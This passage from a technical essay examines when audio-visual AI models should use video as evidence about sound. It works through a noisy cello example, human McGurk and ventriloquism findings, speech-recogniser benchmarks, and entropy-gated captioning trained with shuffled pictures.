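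2. A model that uses this information makes fewer mistakes on ordinary recordings than one that doesn't.
3. An invariant model cannot use it, because it must give the same answer whatever the picture shows.
4. Most of the clips that people give to a model are ordinary recordings.

If all four premises are true, invariance makes a model less accurate in everyday use. The premise about invariant models follows from the definition of invariance. Whether the other three are true depends on how clear the sound is, how often sound and picture disagree, and what the user wants to know.

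### A cello in traffic

Suppose every clip contains either a cello or a trumpet, and the two are equally common. The audio is so noisy that it points to the right instrument only 70% of the time. The picture does so 95% of the time, because the musician is nearly always in shot. Errors in the audio and the picture are independent.

| Audio | Picture | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% |
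| Right | Wrong | 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% |

The two cues disagree in 32% of clips, and the picture is right in 28.5/32 ≈ 89% of those. The best rule therefore follows the picture whenever they disagree and scores 95%. A rule that is invariant to the picture uses only the audio and scores 70%, which is 25 points lower.

Now suppose someone replaces every picture with one chosen at random. The picture is then unrelated to the sound, so following it scores 50%, while the audio-only rule still scores 70%. In a mix of natural clips and clips with random pictures, following the picture is more accurate than the audio-only rule until clips with random pictures make up about 56% of the mix.

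The accuracy a model loses by being invariant to the picture depends on how often the audio is wrong. If the audio were right 97% of the time, the best rule would follow it whenever the two disagreed, and ignoring the picture would not lower accuracy. The loss was also small in Ma and Lin's experiments, where training a model with LoRA to ignore the irrelevant stream barely lowered its accuracy on matched music clips.

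### What is making the sound, and what do you hear?

Video is legitimate evidence for answering "What is making the sound?" because the question is about an event that the camera filmed. "What do you hear?" is only about the soundtrack, so if traffic noise completely drowns out a cello, the correct answer is traffic, even if the video clearly shows someone playing the cello.

In most recordings, the picture is a good guide to both answers. But an answer about the soundtrack is often useful only because it is independent of the picture. Suppose a user who can see a cello asks a model to check the audio. In the example above, an independent "cello" from the audio would raise the user's confidence from 95% to 97.8%, which is how often the picture is right when the cues agree. If the model took its answer from the picture, the user would become more confident without learning anything.

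Whether a system should use one stream as evidence about the other depends on the application. A home monitor that must distinguish a breaking window from the same sound on television should use its camera as well as its microphone, and so should a program that transcribes a noisy meeting. A program that looks for missing sound effects in a dubbed film has to report only what is on the audio track. Captions for deaf viewers should do the same, because these viewers can already see the police car and rely on the caption to know whether its siren is on.

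### What people do

People also combine sound and picture. In the McGurk effect, someone who hears "ba" while watching a face say "ga" often reports "da". In McGurk and MacDonald's original experiment, about 98% of adults and 80% of preschool children reported the fused syllable, according to the review *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes*. Later studies found rates from 18% to 81%. *A causal inference explanation for enhancement of multisensory integration by co-articulation* attributes much of the difference to the original recordings, which repeated the syllable.

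The McGurk effect occurs even when people know that the sound and image are mismatched. *What accounts for individual differences in susceptibility to the McGurk effect?* notes that it also occurs when experimenters tell people to attend to only one stream. Many people would therefore fail a test of invariance even with clear instructions.

The fused answer is still wrong about both the voice and the lips, because nobody in the clip said "da". Magnotti and Beauchamp (2017), in *A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect*, point out that combining voice and lips improves accuracy when they belong to the same talker and reduces it when they don't. A listener therefore has to judge whether the voice and lips have the same source, which researchers call causal inference.

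Ventriloquism shows how strongly people weight each stream. A voice seems to come from the puppet because people usually locate things more precisely by sight than by hearing. In a standard model, described in *Scikit-NeuroMSI*, the perceived location is an average weighted by reliability. If each weight is one divided by the variance of the estimate,

location = (*s*ₐ/σₐ² + *s*ᵥ/σᵥ²) / (1/σₐ² + 1/σᵥ²)

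where *s*ₐ and *s*ᵥ are the locations suggested by hearing and sight, and σₐ and σᵥ are their typical errors. With errors of 8° for hearing and 2° for sight, sight gets 16 times the weight. A voice 10° away from the puppet then seems to come from only 0.6° away. If the view is poor enough, hearing dominates instead, as *Causal inference regulates audiovisual spatial recalibration via its influence on audiovisual perception* explains.

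People also give the picture less weight when it is less likely to belong to the sound. In an experiment in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, a visual signal shifted the reported location of a sound toward itself more when the two were 13.3° apart than when they were 20° apart. *Perception of incongruent audiovisual English consonants* reports that people fuse McGurk syllables less often when voice and lips are out of time by certain amounts. The prior belief that both signals come from one event also influences the strength of the ventriloquist illusion, according to *The Ventriloquist Illusion as a Tool to Study Multisensory Processing*.

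Portillo López (2026, *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*) gave the McGurk test to AV-HuBERT, a speech recogniser that processes voice and lips together. The model produced the fused syllable for 17 of 25 clips in which the voice and lips conflicted (68.0%). Of 44 people who each saw one such clip, 21 reported the fused syllable (47.7%). The model produced it for only one of 25 clips with matching lips, so the conflicting lips caused most of its fused answers. The samples are too small to establish that the model fuses more often than people do.

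### When lip movements help a speech recogniser

In speech transcription, the picture is clearly legitimate evidence, because the user wants to know what the speaker said. Transcription is usually scored by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if a model adds enough words.

Recognisers rely more on lip movements when the audio is noisy. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, added pieces of audio and video to the input in random order and measured how much each piece changed the probability of the output words. In clean speech, the audio accounted for 63–73% of the total change in most of the six models they tested. When the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech (−10 dB), its share fell to 39–46%. In one model, Auto-AVSR, the audio's share stayed at about 57% throughout.

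Cappellazzo and colleagues regard the remaining share as a bias toward audio, since they expect the lips to dominate in such noise. Whether that share is excessive depends on the type of noise. At −10 dB, the models they compared had error rates of 2.6–7.8% with music or environmental sounds and 26.3–40.9% with babble, the sound of many people talking. *AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026) reports error rates of 19–29% for three recognisers using lips alone on the same test set of TED talks. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the audio still helps under music and may do more harm than good under babble.

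The shares also don't measure how many errors the lip video prevents, because they count helpful and harmful changes alike. In *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Lin and Harte (2024) recommend a more direct measure, the effective gain in signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses the benefit of the lip video as an equivalent reduction in noise. They found that a low error rate did not guarantee a high gain.

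Adding video of the lips can also make transcription worse. Jain and Harte tested three recognisers on six datasets without adding noise. Each cell gives the word error rate in percent with audio alone, then with video added.

| Speech | Auto-AVSR | AV-HuBERT | Llama-AVSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 1.0 → 0.9 | 2.0 → 1.5 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| BBC television | 1.5 → 1.8 | 8.3 → 7.3 | 5.1 → 4.6 |
| Six-word commands | 12.6 → 21.5 | 42.4 → 43.0 | 42.3 → 84.1 |
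| Similar commands, spoken while hearing loud noise | 14.0 → 11.7 | 34.0 → 33.6 | 36.4 → 39.2 |
| Volunteers reading sentences | 6.7 → 10.6 | 16.6 → 18.0 | 8.2 → 15.0 |
| Zoom conversations | 25.4 → 26.4 | 36.2 → 34.4 | 88.0 → 128.5 |

The video always showed the person speaking, but it increased errors in 11 of the 18 comparisons. All three models were trained on TED talks, and they read lips far better in TED talks and television than in the other recordings. The speakers in the fourth row heard loud noise through headphones, which made them exaggerate their lip movements, although the recorded audio was clean. Jain and Harte conclude that the models rely on visual features regardless of their quality.

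A poor view can still be useful when combined with sound. On the recordings in the fourth row, Auto-AVSR got 92.5% of the words wrong when lip-reading from the side without audio, but adding this view to the audio reduced its error rate from 14.0% to 11.9%. A developer who discarded any stream that did badly alone would lose this benefit.

Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026) also got mixed results in *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, which tested five recognisers on new YouTube clips chosen to resemble the TED test set in seven respects, including length, head position and noise. Adding video raised the error rates of three recognisers, for example from 16.6% to 18.6% for Whisper-Flamingo. Auto-AVSR's error rate fell from 16.4% to 14.0%, but its training data drew on the same collection of videos.

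Training on damaged video can reduce the harm. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation*, covered speakers' mouths with objects, blurred the picture and added noise to the sound. Their model, CAV2vec, learns to predict features of the clean audio from the damaged video and features of the clean video from the damaged audio. They then tested it on video with hands over the mouth, which it had not seen in training. Its error rate averaged 5.2% across several kinds and levels of audio noise, compared with 6.2% for AV-HuBERT after fine-tuning on similar damage.

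This training teaches the model to fill in missing sound from the picture. A transcriber should do this when a lorry drowns out a word, but a model that describes soundtracks would make errors by doing it, such as reporting a siren for a silent police car.

### Using the picture only when it fits

One reply to the objection is that a model could use the picture only when the picture is clear and appears to belong to the sound, much as people do.

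In the cello example, suppose half of the clips have random pictures and the model can tell which ones, perhaps because the bow doesn't move in time with the notes. It can then follow the picture in natural clips and the audio in the others, which gives an average accuracy of 82.5%. Always following the picture would give 72.5%, and always following the audio 70%. If the model judges the match correctly only 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those of the two cues, it still averages about 80%, though its accuracy on natural clips falls from 95% to 92.5%.

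Disagreement about the instrument is weaker evidence of a mismatch than timing would be. The cues disagree in 32% of natural clips and in 50% of clips with random pictures. If the two kinds of clip are equally common, a disagreement lowers the probability that the picture is genuine from 50% to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.50) ≈ 39%.

Detecting mismatches also doesn't help with a real recording of a silent police car. Its sound and picture belong together, so a model relying on the detector would treat the picture as evidence of a siren. To answer correctly, the model has to recognise that the audio is clear enough to rule out a siren.

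Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Audiovisual Mismatch in Visual-Guide Audio Captioning*, built conditional use into a system that describes the sounds in a clip with help from the picture. An attention mechanism compares the audio with *N* visual features and gives each a share *p*ᵢ of its attention. The system then calculates the normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the attention is on one feature and 1 when it is evenly spread:

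*E* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *N*

A gate *g* between 0 and 1 controls how much visual information reaches the caption:

*g* = σ(*wE* + *b*)

output = (1 − *g*) × audio features + *g* × visual features

Training sets *w* and *b*. With invented values of *w* = −6 and *b* = 3, focused attention (*E* = 0.2) gives *g* = 0.86, so most of the output is visual. Scattered attention (*E* = 0.9) gives *g* = 0.08, so very little of it is visual.

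However, entropy measures how focused the attention is, not whether sound and picture agree. Rain falling across the whole frame might scatter attention even though it matches the sound, and a prominent cello might attract focused attention while the soundtrack plays a trumpet.

The team therefore also trained with mismatched pairs, a method they call stochastic modality shuffling. It has four steps:

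1. Take the visual features of all the clips in a batch.
2. Put them in a random order.
3. Combine the reordered features with the original audio.
4. Train the model to produce the original caption of the audio.

The main version re-pairs clips with 5% probability. Random shuffling leaves one clip in its original place on average, so a few of the shuffled pairs still match.

Xu, Li and colleagues trained on 43,941 ten-second clips from AudioCaps, a dataset of captioned sounds, and tested on 866 others. They compared their system with AVCap, which feeds audio and visual features together into the caption generator. They also shuffled the pictures of some test clips. They scored captions with CIDEr and SPICE, the latter of which compares the objects and relations that captions mention.

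| Test clips with shuffled pictures | CIDEr: AVCap | CIDEr: gated system | SPICE: AVCap | SPICE: gated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.646 | 0.649 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 5% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| 50% | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.158 | 0.168 |
| 100% | 0.636 | 0.627 | 0.157 | 0.168 |

They conclude that their system is more robust because its scores fell less than AVCap's on seven of eight measures. On SPICE, it kept 98.8% of its original score and AVCap kept 92.4%. But nearly all of AVCap's drop on SPICE occurs between 0% and 5% shuffling. Shuffling one clip in twenty should lower an average score by no more than about 5%, even if every affected caption scored zero, yet AVCap's fell by 7% and then hardly changed. The score for unshuffled clips may therefore come from a different setup or run.

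The gated system lost more on CIDEr than AVCap did. With every picture shuffled, it scored 0.627, slightly below the audio-only version's 0.635, so the gate did not fully protect it from misleading pictures. The differences are all small, and the SPICE results suggest interpreting them with caution. On SPICE, the gated system scored 0.168 with random pictures, above the audio-only version's 0.162, although a random picture cannot help describe a sound.

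Even a matching picture raised CIDEr only from 0.635 to 0.649, so ignoring the picture would lose much less in this task than in the example of the cello in traffic.

### Choosing how many pairs to mismatch

A model learns how much to rely on the picture from the proportion of mismatched pairs in training. That proportion acts as an implicit prior, an assumption about how often sound and picture will agree when the model is used. The effect is easy to calculate for the noisy cello and trumpet clips if the label is always the instrument on the soundtrack.

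| Training clips with random pictures | Picture right, all clips | Picture right when the cues disagree | Best rule when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 89% | Follow the picture |
| 5% | 93% | 85% | Follow the picture |
| 50% | 73% | 53% | Follow the picture |
| 75% | 61% | 40% | Follow the audio |
| 100% | 50% | 30% | Follow the audio |

With audio this poor, shuffling 5% of the pictures makes the model a little less confident but does not change its answers. Shuffling a small proportion changes the answers only when the picture and the audio are almost equally reliable. For example, if the audio were right 94% of the time, the best rule would follow the picture if no pictures were shuffled, but the audio if 5% were.

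Xu, Li and colleagues also varied the proportion of shuffled clips in training and tested each version on unshuffled clips. CIDEr was 0.650 with no shuffling, 0.649 at 5%, 0.631 at 50% and 0.622 at 100%. This decline would be expected if more shuffling trains the model to use helpful visual information less. However, the score at 100% is below the audio-only version's 0.635, so lost visual information may not be the only reason for the decline.

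How developers choose the replacement pictures also matters. In the table, a random picture shows the right instrument half the time. If each mismatched clip instead shows the other instrument, the picture becomes uninformative when half the clips are mismatched. Above that proportion, it becomes evidence against the instrument it shows. With 80% of clips mismatched in this way, a model could be right 77% of the time by naming the instrument not shown. Ma and Lin's balanced grids avoid this problem.

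No single proportion of mismatched pairs suits both questions. For "What is making the sound?", the training data should reflect how often sound and picture disagree in the recordings the model will process. For "What do you hear?", the picture should not help predict the answer, as in the complete grids. A developer could train one model on both by using unaltered recordings for questions about the event and grids for questions about the soundtrack. Swapped clips would have no label for questions about the event, because no single event produced them, just as they have none for questions about both streams. To test whether the model had learned the difference, a researcher could ask it both questions about the same noisy recording, then swap the picture and ask again. The swap should affect only its answer about the event.
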